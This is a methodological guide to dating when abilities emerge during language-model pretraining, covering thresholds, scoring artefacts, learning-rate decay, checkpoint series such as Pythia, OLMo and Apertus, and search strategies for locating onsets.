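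A persistence rule is clearer when stated in steps or tokens than as a number of tests, because the amount of training the tests cover depends on their spacing. Rydel tested every 25 epochs (passes through the training data), so ten tests covered 225 epochs. Three language-model checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart cover 40 billion tokens.

A rule that requires a behaviour to persist across many checkpoints excludes behaviours that last only briefly, and abilities that come and go, like those in OLMo 3, may never satisfy it. Such a rule also cannot confirm an onset at the end of a run. For example, if a model first passes at the last checkpoint, a rule that requires two passes leaves the onset undecided, and researchers should record that the last test passed.

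New questions are a better check on whether a checkpoint passed because it was lucky in the questions it got. In the invented example, the researcher could give the 2k checkpoint another 400 questions, and a model that was guessing would have only about a 2.3% chance of passing again. The researcher should judge the new score separately, because the old score was the reason for picking that checkpoint, and combining the two would bring back any luck in the old one.

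Testing on fresh items does not rule out shortcuts. If the model has learned that the longest option is often right, it will also do well on new questions written in the same way. Passing again confirms the score, but the model may have learned a simpler behaviour than the test was meant to measure.

### Whether all-or-nothing scores create the jumps

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress on single tokens look like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the score rises from 3% to 33%, and when p reaches 0.95, the score is 77%.

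*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case. Let Z be a continuous score that the test does not report, and τ the level that it needs to reach for a right answer. The test then reports only

A = P(Z > τ)

If the model's underlying score Z has no random variation and grows smoothly as z = a log t + b (the text uses model scale in place of t), A jumps from 0 to 1 when z passes τ, even though the score itself does not jump.

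This objection casts more doubt on how abrupt an onset is than on when it happens. The step at which a model starts to give complete, correct answers is a real fact about the run, and it may be the one that matters to users. But there may be no sudden change inside the model at that step, and researchers who look for one could waste their time.

According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some discontinuities could be real and encouraged researchers to study models' internal representations. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets their argument as mainly about prediction. On this reading, a change that researchers can foresee using a continuous score is no longer emergent in the sense of being unpredictable.

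The most direct reply came from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which tested intermediate checkpoints on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. It compared accuracy with two continuous scores. One was the probability of the right option. The other was the Brier score,

B = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j (y_ij − ŷ_ij)²

where ŷ_ij is the probability that the model gives to option j of question i, and y_ij is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75, and a perfect one scores 0. All three measures began to improve once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create that turning point.

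This is good evidence against the strongest version of the objection, although the horizontal axis was loss, not training steps. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so a sharp turn plotted against loss could look more gradual when plotted against steps. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not all.

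Even with continuous scores, how sudden a change looks depends on the scale. A rise in the log-odds of the right answer from −5 to −4 raises its probability from 0.7% to 1.8%, while an equal rise from −1 to 0 raises it from 27% to 50%. A steady rise in log-odds can therefore look abrupt as a probability. It is safest to plot accuracy, probability and log-probability together, and to call a change abrupt only if it is abrupt in all three.

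### What an average over items can hide

The opposite error is also possible, because averaging can make abrupt changes look smooth. Suppose the model learns each item i at a single step T_i and never loses it. Ignoring lucky guesses, the average score is then

s(t) = (number of items with T_i ≤ t) / n

If the items' onsets are spread evenly between steps 10k and 50k, the average score rises in a straight line from 0% to 100%, even though each item changes in a single step. A 50% threshold puts emergence at step 30k, the median item's onset, which may not correspond to any particular event in the model.

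Average training loss can hide changes in the same way. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* cites Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), who found that sudden breakthroughs happen often during training but don't show up in the average loss.

Mixing easy and hard items causes a different problem. Suppose the model learns the easy half of the items at step 8k and the hard half at step 64k. Raising the threshold from 40% to 60% then moves the measured onset from step 8k to step 64k. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends looking at easy and hard items separately before claiming that an ability has emerged, and also varying the prompts.

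Researchers can avoid both problems by finding an onset for each item and reporting the median and the spread. But results on single items are noisy. A model that guesses at random on every test will, on average, first get a four-option question right on the fourth test. Item onsets therefore need a persistence rule, or a continuous measure such as the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most probable wrong one.

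### Fixing the rule in advance

Many rules are reasonable, so a researcher who has already seen the curve can easily pick one that supports a favourite explanation. Researchers should therefore write down the rule before the main tests begin, including the items, the prompt, the score, the chance level, the threshold, any persistence rule, and what happens if no checkpoint passes. A pilot on another seed or a smaller model can show whether the rule works without revealing the main run's results.

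The main threshold should depend on the purpose of the study. For early warning of a dangerous behaviour, a low threshold with a strict limit on false crossings makes sense. For finding when a model became useful for a task, a fixed score near the level users need is better. For comparing the order in which behaviours emerge, the evidence so far supports using fixed scores.

Researchers should then report the onset under several other thresholds. Chang and Bergen repeated their analysis with cutoffs at 10% steps between chance and the minimum. Nearly every significant effect kept the same direction, so their conclusions about which kinds of words come first do not depend on the 50% cutoff.

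In the invented example, the score goes 20% of the way from chance to its final value by step 8k, 50% by 16k and 80% by 32k. The behaviour therefore developed gradually, over roughly a fourfold increase in training. If the score had passed all three levels between the same two checkpoints, any threshold from 20% to 80% would have given the same emergence date, and measuring how fast the score changed would have required more closely spaced checkpoints.

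## Choosing a series of checkpoints

Researchers can only test checkpoints that somebody saved, whatever threshold they choose. Few can afford to train a model with billions of parameters, so most rely on a published series, and the schedule on which its checkpoints were saved limits which onsets they can date.

### What a series needs to offer

The run has to show the behaviour at some point, preferably at its final checkpoint. The series should also offer:

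- a checkpoint from before the expected onset, because otherwise the onset is left-censored
- training data in a known order, so that researchers can look up what the model read before and during the change
- several seeds or sizes, to show whether a date holds for more than one run
- post-training checkpoints, if the behaviour may appear only in that stage

Biderman and colleagues set similar requirements for Pythia and found that no existing suite met them. By their count, the model with the fewest public checkpoints in each suite had 30 for GPT-Neo, eight for BLOOM and two for OPT, compared with 154 for Pythia.

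Pythia's developers also kept the design as similar as possible across model sizes, even where they expected this to make the small models worse. That makes it easier to attribute a difference in onset to size, but the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) still varies. It peaks at 0.001 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.00012 for the 12-billion-parameter one, so size is not the only possible reason two Pythia models learn something at different times.

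### The main open series

Most of the checkpoint series that researchers can currently use come from four model families. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) makes the OLMo models, and the Swiss AI Initiative makes Apertus.

| | Pythia | OLMo 2 | OLMo 3 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes | 14M to 12B | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 7B, 32B | 8B, 70B |
| Pretraining tokens | 300B | 3.9T to 6.1T | Up to 5.9T | 15T |
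| First checkpoint | Step 0 | Step 0 (1B); step 1,000 or earlier (7B) | Step 0 | 210B tokens (8B) |
| Spacing | Powers of two to step 512, then every 1,000 steps (2.1B tokens) | 10,000 steps early in the 1B; as little as 1,000 in the 7B | About 4B tokens (7B) | About 210B tokens (8B) |
| Pretraining runs per size | Ten up to 410M; otherwise one on each of two versions of the data | One | One | One |
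| Data | Fixed order and public loader, but the text is no longer distributed | Public | Public | Scripts to reconstruct it |

Pythia is by far the best series for studying early onsets. It has 13 checkpoints in the first 4.2 billion tokens, whereas OLMo 3 7B has two. Pythia's copying improves suddenly between steps 512 and 1,000, and a series with checkpoints as sparse as OLMo's would show only that this happened somewhere in the first 4.2 billion tokens. Pythia is also the only one of the four series with many seeds, which were added in the later extension that Baherwani and colleagues used. Its main weakness is that its models are small and had little training by current standards, so many behaviours of interest never appear in them.

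OLMo 2 is useful for behaviours that need a stronger model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini et al., 2025) describes the release of its weights, data, code, training logs and thousands of checkpoints. The official 1B series has few early checkpoints, with a gap of 21 billion tokens between step 0 and step 10,000. To fill this gap, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* starts from the official step-0 model and repeats the beginning of the run. Training is not perfectly repeatable, so the new checkpoints may perform slightly differently from the originals. Both series have checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, and researchers should compare their scores there before using the repeat run to date when a behaviour emerged in the original.

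For behaviours that may arise after pretraining, OLMo 3 is the strongest choice. Ettinger and colleagues released its whole training process and made the models traceable to their training data. Ai2's repository for *Olmo 3 7B Think* has checkpoints from post-training too, and cbai-eval-awareness adds early fine-tuning checkpoints, trained on the same data in the same order as Ai2's. OLMo 2 offers fewer post-training checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used every one released for OLMo 2 7B Instruct, which were one every 60 steps up to step 360, plus the final model.

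For OLMo 3, cumulative tokens are a safer axis than step numbers. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3 1025 7B*, file names give the stage and then the step, and the step count restarts with each stage. Sorting by step number alone would therefore place stage2-step1000 near the beginning, although it comes from midtraining, more than 1.4 million steps into the run. The tokens per step also seem to differ between stages. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists pretraining checkpoints up to step 1,413,814 and midtraining checkpoints up to step 47,600, which works out at about 4.2 million tokens per step in pretraining and 2.1 million in midtraining.

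The Apertus series is much coarser. Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509* keeps its intermediate checkpoints on separate branches of the model's repository. There is also a newer version 1.5, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose weights require a login and acceptance of conditions. Researchers should check which checkpoints come with version 1.5 before planning a study around it, since a finished model alone can't show when a behaviour emerged.

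### Persona vectors in OLMo 3 and Apertus

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the first checkpoint matters. Adding a persona vector to a model's activations while it writes, which researchers call steering, strengthens the corresponding character trait. The study looked for the point at which these vectors form in OLMo 3 7B for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

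The team gave the base model text to continue instead of instructions. Each prompt described a character called Alex, either with the trait or with its opposite, and then began a sentence such as one about Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. There were 20 situations and five pairs of descriptions for each trait. Another language model scored the continuations from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the team kept only those that passed 50 on both. The persona vector is the difference between two averages,

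v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

where h̄⁺ is the mean activation in one layer over the continuations that show the trait, and h̄⁻ is the same for the opposite. To test the vector, the team changed the activations h in that layer while the model continued new, neutral prompts:

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here μ is the average size of the activations and c is the steering strength. The result is how much the trait score rises compared with the same model without steering.

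They used 17 checkpoints, at 4.2, 8.4, 13, 21, 29, 38, 42, 63, 84, 126, 210 and 415 billion tokens and then at 1.2, 3.0, 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1 trillion. Seven of these fall in the first 1% of training, where they expected the change. Working vectors first appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. The effect of the evil vector levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while humour was still hard to steer at the end of pretraining.

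The team compared the vectors with two controls, random directions and vectors computed after randomly mixing up which continuations showed the trait. At five checkpoints, the real vectors had three to ten times the effect of these controls, so it is unlikely that any vector of the same size would have worked. The early vectors even steered the finished, post-trained model, although the trait's direction changed a good deal by the end of pretraining. The vector from the earliest usable checkpoint had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final direction.

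The date of 13 billion tokens is less exact than the checkpoint spacing suggests. At the earlier checkpoints, the model could not write enough coherent text that expressed a trait, so the team had no vector to test. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors may have formed earlier. They call 13 billion tokens a lower bound, but in the notation used here it is an upper bound on T, and the data give no lower bound. Recording each checkpoint's activations while it reads the same prewritten text might help, because the model would not need to write fluently.

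The team repeated the study on Apertus 8B with 15 checkpoints. Persona vectors already worked at the first, which was at 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining. This shows that they form fairly early in a second family of models, but it cannot confirm an onset near 13 billion tokens, because the first Apertus checkpoint comes after about 16 times as many tokens. For evil, the team used a steering strength of 0.2 up to 4.2 trillion tokens and 0.5 afterwards, because stronger steering made the early checkpoints incoherent. A rise in the curve for evil just after 4.2 trillion tokens could therefore come from the stronger steering alone.

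An earlier study, *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025), found that a similar ability emerged much later in training. In it, She, Li and colleagues saved checkpoints of a model called CrystalCoder every 15,000 steps and briefly fine-tuned each one on dialogue. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, although the model could already express anger when prompted.

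The two studies may disagree partly because they set the strength of steering differently. She and colleagues multiplied their vectors by 40 at every checkpoint, whereas the persona study scaled its vectors to the size of the activations, which can change a lot during training. Merrill (2024), in *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, passed 500 documents through checkpoints of an older 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and found that activations tended to shrink in every layer but the last. If CrystalCoder's activations shrank in the same way, a fixed multiplier would have had a stronger relative effect later in training, and steering could have started to work without any new representation. This is only one possible explanation, because the studies also differ in their models, traits and methods of finding the direction.

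### Learning-rate decay

The learning rate usually rises during a short warm-up and then falls for the rest of the run, which is called decay or annealing. A model often improves as its learning rate falls, because smaller updates let the weights settle. A score can therefore cross the threshold partly because the learning rate has fallen.

OLMo 2 7B shows how much the learning rate can differ between checkpoints. After a warm-up of 2,000 steps, it followed a cosine curve planned for 5 trillion tokens. As a fraction of its peak, the learning rate after t trillion tokens was roughly

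0.1 + 0.45 · (1 + cos(πt/5))

This gives a learning rate of 91% of the peak after 1 trillion tokens and 69% after 2 trillion. Pretraining stopped at around 4 trillion, when the rate was still about a fifth of its peak. The rate then fell to zero during midtraining.

Walsh and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the effect of the final drop in learning rate from that of new data. They took the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and trained several copies for another 50 billion tokens each while lowering the learning rate to zero. One copy got more of the original data. Others got new mixes, including one that combined filtered web pages and reference works with a large share of mathematics.

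| Training after the checkpoint | Multiple-choice tests | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Original data, learning rate to zero | 74.0 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| New data with mathematics, learning rate to zero | 75.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |

Scores on the multiple-choice tests rose by 6.1 points with the new mix, and by 4.4 points with the original data and a falling learning rate. Some of the 4.4 points may come from the extra tokens, but these lengthened training by only about 1%. With a threshold of 72%, the checkpoint would have failed before the decay and passed after it. The mathematics score did not improve on the original data, so its jump must come from the new mix. That mix included a few training questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, so training on similar questions may explain part of the jump.

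Adding the same few points to every score from before the learning-rate decay would give a curve of the wrong shape, because decay doesn't improve every checkpoint equally. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) measured how much the loss fell during decay in models with 0.13 and 0.6 billion parameters. The drop tended to be larger later in training, at higher learning rates, and with smaller batches.

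Comparisons between runs can go wrong in the same way. Walsh and colleagues trained versions of OLMo 2 7B with different peak learning rates. The higher rates gave a lower loss at first but a higher one later, and one pair of curves crossed well after 200 billion tokens. When the team took checkpoints at 300 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero, the versions ended with almost the same loss. A researcher who compared only the original checkpoints might have concluded that one version learned faster.

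Internal measurements can change too. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) compared how an Ai2 model organised concepts at 30 of its 267 published checkpoints. During midtraining, the structures differed while the learning rate was high and became more alike as the rate approached zero. A study looking for when a representation becomes stable could instead detect the end of the learning-rate schedule.

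The learning-rate warm-up matters when a behaviour emerges very early. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) gives its length in Pythia as 1,430 steps. The first 12 checkpoints and the jump in copying between steps 512 and 1,000 fall within that period. With a slower warm-up, the jump might well come later.

### A short decay run from each checkpoint

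The usual remedy is to copy each checkpoint, train the copy briefly while lowering the learning rate to zero, and test the result. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) did this with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. It took checkpoints every 5,000 to 10,000 steps and gave each a separate decay run of 5 billion tokens before starting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

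This is easiest when the main run keeps its learning rate constant after the warm-up, as in a warmup–stable–decay schedule. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of models trained this way, points out that a cosine schedule depends on a stopping point fixed in advance. By the time its intermediate checkpoints are saved, the learning rate has already decayed by a different amount for each one. With a constant rate, the decay runs from all the checkpoints start at the same learning rate. In a trial with a smaller model, a decay over 20,000 steps also gave a lower final loss than a cosine schedule at the 100,000-step scale.

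Another common recipe makes the decay about 20% as long as the training before it. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) multiplies the peak learning rate by

f = 1 − √x

where x is the completed share of the decay run, from 0 to 1. The learning rate falls quickly at first and has already halved after a quarter of the decay run.

The compute needed depends on the number of checkpoints. Twenty decay runs of 5 billion tokens each need 100 billion tokens, a third of the length of a full Pythia run. If each checkpoint has had twice as much training as the last, and each decay run is 20% as long as the training before it, the decay runs total less than 40% of the original run. That is still a lot of compute for a model the size of OLMo 3, so it makes sense to find the approximate onset with the original checkpoints and then decay only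 a few around it. These should include checkpoints from before the first original one that passes, because the decayed models may pass sooner.

The decay run also trains the model further, which makes it harder to date the behaviour. Suppose a checkpoint at 100 billion tokens fails the test but passes after a decay run of 5 billion. The lower learning rate may have revealed the behaviour, or the extra data may have taught it. The original run's checkpoint at 105 billion tokens is a control, since it has had the same amount of training without the extra decay. If it also passes, the decay was not necessary. The decay run should use the original data mix, ideally the same batches in the same order, and the report should give both token counts.

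Averaging checkpoints is cheaper because it needs no training. *WSM* (2025) shows why it can imitate decay. Let θ₀ be the weights of the first of several consecutive checkpoints, and let u_i be the change in the weights between checkpoint i − 1 and checkpoint i. An average that gives checkpoint j the weight c_j, with the weights adding up to 1, equals

θ₀ + Σ w_i u_i, where w_i = c_i + c_{i+1} + … + c_k

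An equally weighted average of five checkpoints includes 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the four successive changes between them. Later updates therefore count for less, as they would under a falling learning rate. But the updates come from a run at the full rate, and a real decay would have produced different updates and different weights. An average also doesn't correspond to an exact point in training, because it draws on a whole stretch of it, as the merged OLMo 3 checkpoints of Wen and colleagues did.

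Decay runs show how capable a model would have been if training had ended at a given checkpoint, which not every study needs to know. *ZEMA* (2026), a paper on a new training algorithm, warns that its checkpoints at 0.4 billion tokens are not comparable with finished runs of that length, because its schedule was set for 3.2 billion. It still compares two algorithms at each checkpoint, since both followed the same schedule. The original checkpoints are also the right ones for studying what happened during the run itself.

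### Changes in the data and the length of documents

Midtraining usually combines the end of the learning-rate decay with new data, so a behaviour that appears then has at least two possible causes. In OLMo 2 7B, the GSM8K score rose from 24.1 to 67.5 between the end of pretraining and the final base model. The run on unchanged data shows that this was not the sudden appearance of an ability that had been developing for trillions of tokens, though the scores alone could suggest that. Researchers can use the same control elsewhere by continuing from the last pretraining checkpoint with the old data and the new learning-rate schedule.

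Even if the training data stays the same, its effect can change later in the run. One of the two Pythia suites was trained on a version of the Pile from which the developers had removed near-duplicates. This left 207 billion tokens, so the models began to see the same text again at around step 98,700. Biderman and colleagues found no evidence that the repetition harmed benchmark scores, but it could still affect a study of memorisation. Comparing the two suites around that step would show whether it did.

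Training on longer documents raises a similar problem. OLMo 2 trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens and Pythia on sequences of 2,048. If a test prompt is longer than any sequence the model was trained on, the model may fail because of the prompt's length, not because it lacks the behaviour. An ability that first appears in OLMo 3's long-document stage may have existed earlier on shorter prompts. Researchers should test a short version of the prompt at every checkpoint and treat success on the long version as a separate behaviour.

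The last model in a series may not be a checkpoint from a single run. Walsh and colleagues midtrained OLMo 2 7B three times from the same checkpoint, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the three resulting models. For the 13B and 32B models, they averaged four runs. These runs are parallel branches, so checkpoints from different branches do not follow one another in time. If the final model shows a behaviour, researchers should next test the model at the end of each branch. If none of those models shows it, the behaviour came from the averaging and has no onset in any single run.

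### Faulty files and missing data

Published checkpoints can also be wrong. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia series, the file for step 116,000 contains the wrong weights, which Wang and colleagues traced to a different training run. These weights do not fit between those at steps 115,000 and 117,000, which are almost the same. The error has been there since the first upload, and users cannot repair the file. Wang and colleagues left out every measurement that depended on it.

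In an emergence study, the checkpoint file for step 116,000 could make it look as if a behaviour had briefly vanished or had appeared for a single test. Researchers should treat that step as missing, which leaves a gap of 2,000 steps between usable checkpoints.

Similar errors are easy to look for. A checkpoint's weights should not differ from those of the checkpoints just before and after it by far more than those two differ from each other. Another check is to measure the loss of every checkpoint on the same held-out text, although a file from another run may have a normal loss. Checking the weights requires downloading the whole series, and the Pythia-1B checkpoints alone are 311 gigabytes.

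The training logs also have gaps. Wang and colleagues found that the public log for Pythia-1B joins records from three runs after restarts and lacks the first 2,000 steps. The 14- and 31-million-parameter models have no public log. A researcher who wants to know whether a behaviour's onset coincided with a bump in the training loss may need to recompute the loss from the checkpoints.

Missing data is a harder problem. Pythia's loader is useful only to someone who has the training text, the Pile, which was no longer available by the time of Baherwani and colleagues' study. Without a copy, researchers can still find when a behaviour emerges in Pythia, but they cannot see what the model was trained on just before that point or repeat that part of the run with altered data. Researchers looking for a cause in the data may be better off with OLMo 2 or OLMo 3, even though these have fewer early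 checkpoints.

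## Spacing the tests and searching for the onset

Once researchers have chosen a series, they need to decide which of its checkpoints to test. Pythia has 154 for each run, so testing them all for ten seeds at five sizes would take 7,700 tests per prompt. Testing fewer checkpoints leaves a wider interval around each onset, and the spacing determines where in training the intervals are widest.

### Even and logarithmic spacing

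Suppose the budget allows K = 20 intervals over a run of N = 143,000 steps. With even spacing, test number k comes at step

t_k = kN/K

and every interval is 7,150 steps wide. With logarithmic spacing that starts at step 1, it comes at step

t_k = N^(k/K)

so each test comes at about 1.8 times the step of the one before. The first intervals are only a step or two wide, and the last is about 64,000 steps wide.

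| True onset | Interval with even spacing | Interval with logarithmic spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Step 700 | 0 to 7,150 | 685 to 1,240 |
| Step 10,000 | 7,150 to 14,300 | 7,350 to 13,310 |
| Step 130,000 | 128,700 to 135,850 | 79,000 to 143,000 |

Even spacing limits the absolute error. The middle of the interval containing the onset is never more than 3,575 steps from the true onset, which is very good for an onset at step 130,000 but useless for one at step 700. With logarithmic spacing, which limits the relative error, researchers can report the geometric mean of the interval's two ends, √(t_{k−1} · t_k), and the true onset will be within a factor of about 1.35 of it, whenever it occurs. Logarithmic intervals are narrower than even ones up to about step 13,000, or 9% of the run.

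Logarithmic spacing is better for a first look at a behaviour that could emerge anywhere from step 100 to step 100,000, and for anything likely to emerge early. It needs a separate test at step 0, because zero has no logarithm. Even spacing is better for late changes, such as those around the start of a new data mix. It is also better for behaviours that may come and go late in training, because the logarithmic grid leaves 45% of the run between its last two tests.

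If each test comes at r times the step of the one before, covering N training steps takes ln N / ln r intervals, rounded up. Over 143,000 steps, locating an onset to within a factor of two takes 18 intervals, and locating it to within 10% takes 125.

Many projects mix the two. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small models on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and multiplication. He saved a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 10,000, every 500 up to step 50,000 and every 2,000 after that. This gave a 200,000-step run 256 checkpoints, instead of the roughly 2,000 it would have had if he had saved every 100 steps throughout. Onsets ranged from step 100 to step 56,000, so even spacing would have either produced too many checkpoints or been too coarse. Even 100 steps was too coarse for the easiest task, comparing two-digit numbers.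 Two of the six model sizes could already do it at step 100, the first test after training began, so their recorded onsets are only upper bounds.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* used another mixture of spacings for runs of a billion tokens. The team saved a checkpoint every million tokens up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million after that. With two extra checkpoints at the start, each model had only 30. Neighbouring checkpoints differ in token count by a factor of 2 at the start of each tenfold stretch and by a factor of 1.1 at the end.

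### The gap between steps 512 and 1,000 in Pythia

Induction heads form in Pythia just where the checkpoints switch from powers of two to every 1,000 steps. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reports an induction score of 0.019 at step 512 and 0.93 at the next checkpoint, step 1,000, in five suites of 70 to 410 million parameters.

The paper links this shared timing to batch size and context length (the number of tokens in each training sequence). The evidence is weaker than five matching onset steps would be, because the tests would have given the same results if one model had formed its induction heads at step 520 and another at step 990, nearly twice as late. The results do rule out tenfold differences in onset.

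They do establish the order of two events. At step 512, the precursor (the previous-token head) already scored 0.37, well above the paper's threshold of 0.10, while the induction score was still close to zero. In general, suppose event A happened between tests a₀ and a₁, and event B between tests b₀ and b₁. Researchers can be sure that A came first only if

a₁ ≤ b₀

and the lead of A over B is then somewhere between b₀ − a₁ and b₁ − a₀.

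These limits matter for claims about how much warning a precursor gives. Billa followed RankMe, a measure of how many dimensions a model's activations effectively use, in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. On a set of logic puzzles, RankMe fell sharply and recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. Billa gives the lead as roughly 49,000 steps, counting from step 1,000 to step 50,000. RankMe clearly changed before accuracy did, but the length of the lead is uncertain. Accuracy could have started to rise soon after step 10,000, which would make the lead as short as 9,000 steps. If onset were defined as reaching 50% accuracy, the lead would be more than 49,000 steps.

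### Binary search

If a behaviour never disappears once it has emerged, researchers can find its onset without testing most of the checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues used binary search on Pythia, which works like this:

1. Test the last checkpoint. If it fails, there is nothing to search for.
2. Make sure that an early checkpoint, such as the one at step 0, fails. If the earliest one passes, the onset is left-censored.
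3. Test the checkpoint halfway down the list between the failing end and the passing end.
4. If it passes, make it the new passing end. If it fails, make it the new failing end.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the two ends are neighbours, and report the midpoint between them.

Each test halves the remaining list. With 154 checkpoints, the search takes seven or eight tests once researchers have tested the two ends. Suppose the first checkpoint that passes is at step 38,000. Researchers would test steps 66,000 (pass), 28,000 (fail), 47,000 (pass), 37,000 (fail), 42,000 (pass), 39,000 (pass) and 38,000 (pass). The onset is therefore between steps 37,000 and 38,000, and the estimate is 37,500.

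The search always ends at a checkpoint that fails followed by one that passes, so it finds a real crossing of the threshold. It may not be the first crossing, though. Here are the scores from two invented runs, with a threshold of 50%:

| Step | 0 | 10k | 20k | 30k | 40k | 50k | 60k | 70k | 80k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 5% | 20% | 62% | 35% | 30% | 41% | 58% | 70% | 74% |
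| Run B | 5% | 20% | 62% | 66% | 58% | 35% | 20% | 12% | 10% |

In run A, the search tests step 40k (fail), step 60k (pass) and step 50k (fail), and gives an onset of 55k. The behaviour first appeared between steps 10k and 20k, but the search never tests that part of the run. In run B, the last checkpoint fails, so the search never starts and no onset is recorded. Something similar could happen with the logic puzzles that Billa used. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model reached 28% at step 100,000 and later dropped to 4%, so with a threshold of 20%, a researcher who tested the last checkpoint first would record no onset.

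Noise is also a problem, because one wrong result makes the search continue in the wrong part of the run, and later tests cannot correct the mistake. If each of eight tests had a 5% chance of a wrong result, the search would be free of errors only 66% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent tests at each checkpoint would raise this to 94%, but would require three times as many tests. In practice, errors occur mostly at checkpoints with scores near the threshold, so it makes sense to repeat only those tests.

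Researchers can also look for reversals after the search by testing some of the checkpoints it skipped. If there were no reversals, all those before the estimated onset should fail and all those after it should pass. But if the behaviour had briefly appeared at 10% of the earlier checkpoints, testing 20 of them at random would still leave a 12% chance of missing it. With that many extra tests, the binary search no longer saves much over a scan of the whole run.

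### A coarse scan followed by dense tests

The safer procedure starts by testing widely spaced checkpoints across the run. Researchers then look for every pair of neighbouring tests where the result changes, in either direction, and test the checkpoints between them. Finally, they repeat the tests on either side of each change with new items.

In the two invented runs, testing at steps 0, 20k, 40k, 60k and 80k is enough to find the crossings. Run A gives fail, pass, fail, pass, pass, so it has two upward crossings and one downward. Run B gives fail, pass, pass, fail, fail, so it has one of each. Testing midway between adjacent steps with different results then narrows each crossing to a 10k-step interval.

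On Pythia, a scan of 21 checkpoints spread evenly through the list leaves six or seven untested ones in each gap. If a behaviour appears once and disappears once, finding both changes takes at most 35 tests in total, plus the repeats. That is three to four times as many as a binary search needs, but less than a quarter of the full series. Binary search is less risky within a gap than across the full list, because a reversal there can shift the answer by only a few checkpoints. Testing every checkpoint in the gap is still better if the curve jumps around.

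The coarse scan can use fewer test items than the dense one. Near a score of 50%, 100 items give a standard error of 5 percentage points and 400 items give 2.5. If the coarse scan uses the smaller set, researchers should also follow up scores just below the threshold.

A scan can still miss a behaviour that appears briefly between tests. If the scan of run A had used steps 10k, 30k, 50k and 70k, it would have shown three failures and a pass, and missed the early peak. A simple check is to run a second scan with the tests shifted by half an interval.

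### Recreating checkpoints that nobody saved

Dense testing requires closely spaced checkpoints, and the onset may fall in a gap where the developers saved none. Researchers who have the training code and data can sometimes fill the gap by resuming training from the last checkpoint before it. For Pythia, filling the gap between steps 512 and 1,000 takes 488 steps of training, or 0.34% of the full run.

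To continue the original run exactly, a resumed run needs the saved weights, the optimiser state, the right place in the learning-rate schedule, and the same batches in the same order. The optimiser state consists of the running averages of past updates that common training methods such as AdamW keep for each weight. The resumed run should continue to the next published checkpoint so that researchers can compare the two sets of weights, or at least their scores. If the scores differ a lot, the recreated checkpoints are a poor guide to what happened in the original run.

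*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) suggests why the batches matter. Truong trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 97, continued each checkpoint three times with different batches, and measured how the test loss responded to a brief increase in weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. At 500 steps, differences between the starting checkpoints accounted for 93% of the variation and the continuations for the other 7%. At 2,000 steps, the starting checkpoints accounted for only 53%. The models were very small and the experiment did not measure an onset, but the result is a reason to keep resumed runs short and not to change the data order.

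The other method is to train the whole run again and save different checkpoints. Truong did this in two passes:

- In the first pass, he recorded the loss, accuracy and overall size of the weights every 100 steps, along with a hash, a short code that changes if any weight changes. He saved no checkpoints.
- He then chose steps by a rule that he had fixed before these runs began. The rule divided the period before each model first reached 95% test accuracy into nine combinations of weight size and training loss, and took the most central point that each run had in each combination.
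- In the second pass, he retrained every model from its seed and saved only the chosen steps. The program compared each hash with the one from the first pass, and stopped the run if they did not match.

This method saved 145 checkpoints from 20 runs of 30,000 steps each, while saving every 100 steps would have produced about 6,000. An emergence study could use the same method by recording test scores in the first pass and saving checkpoints around each crossing in the second. Researchers should still set the selection rule in advance, so that they can't pick whichever steps fit their explanation.

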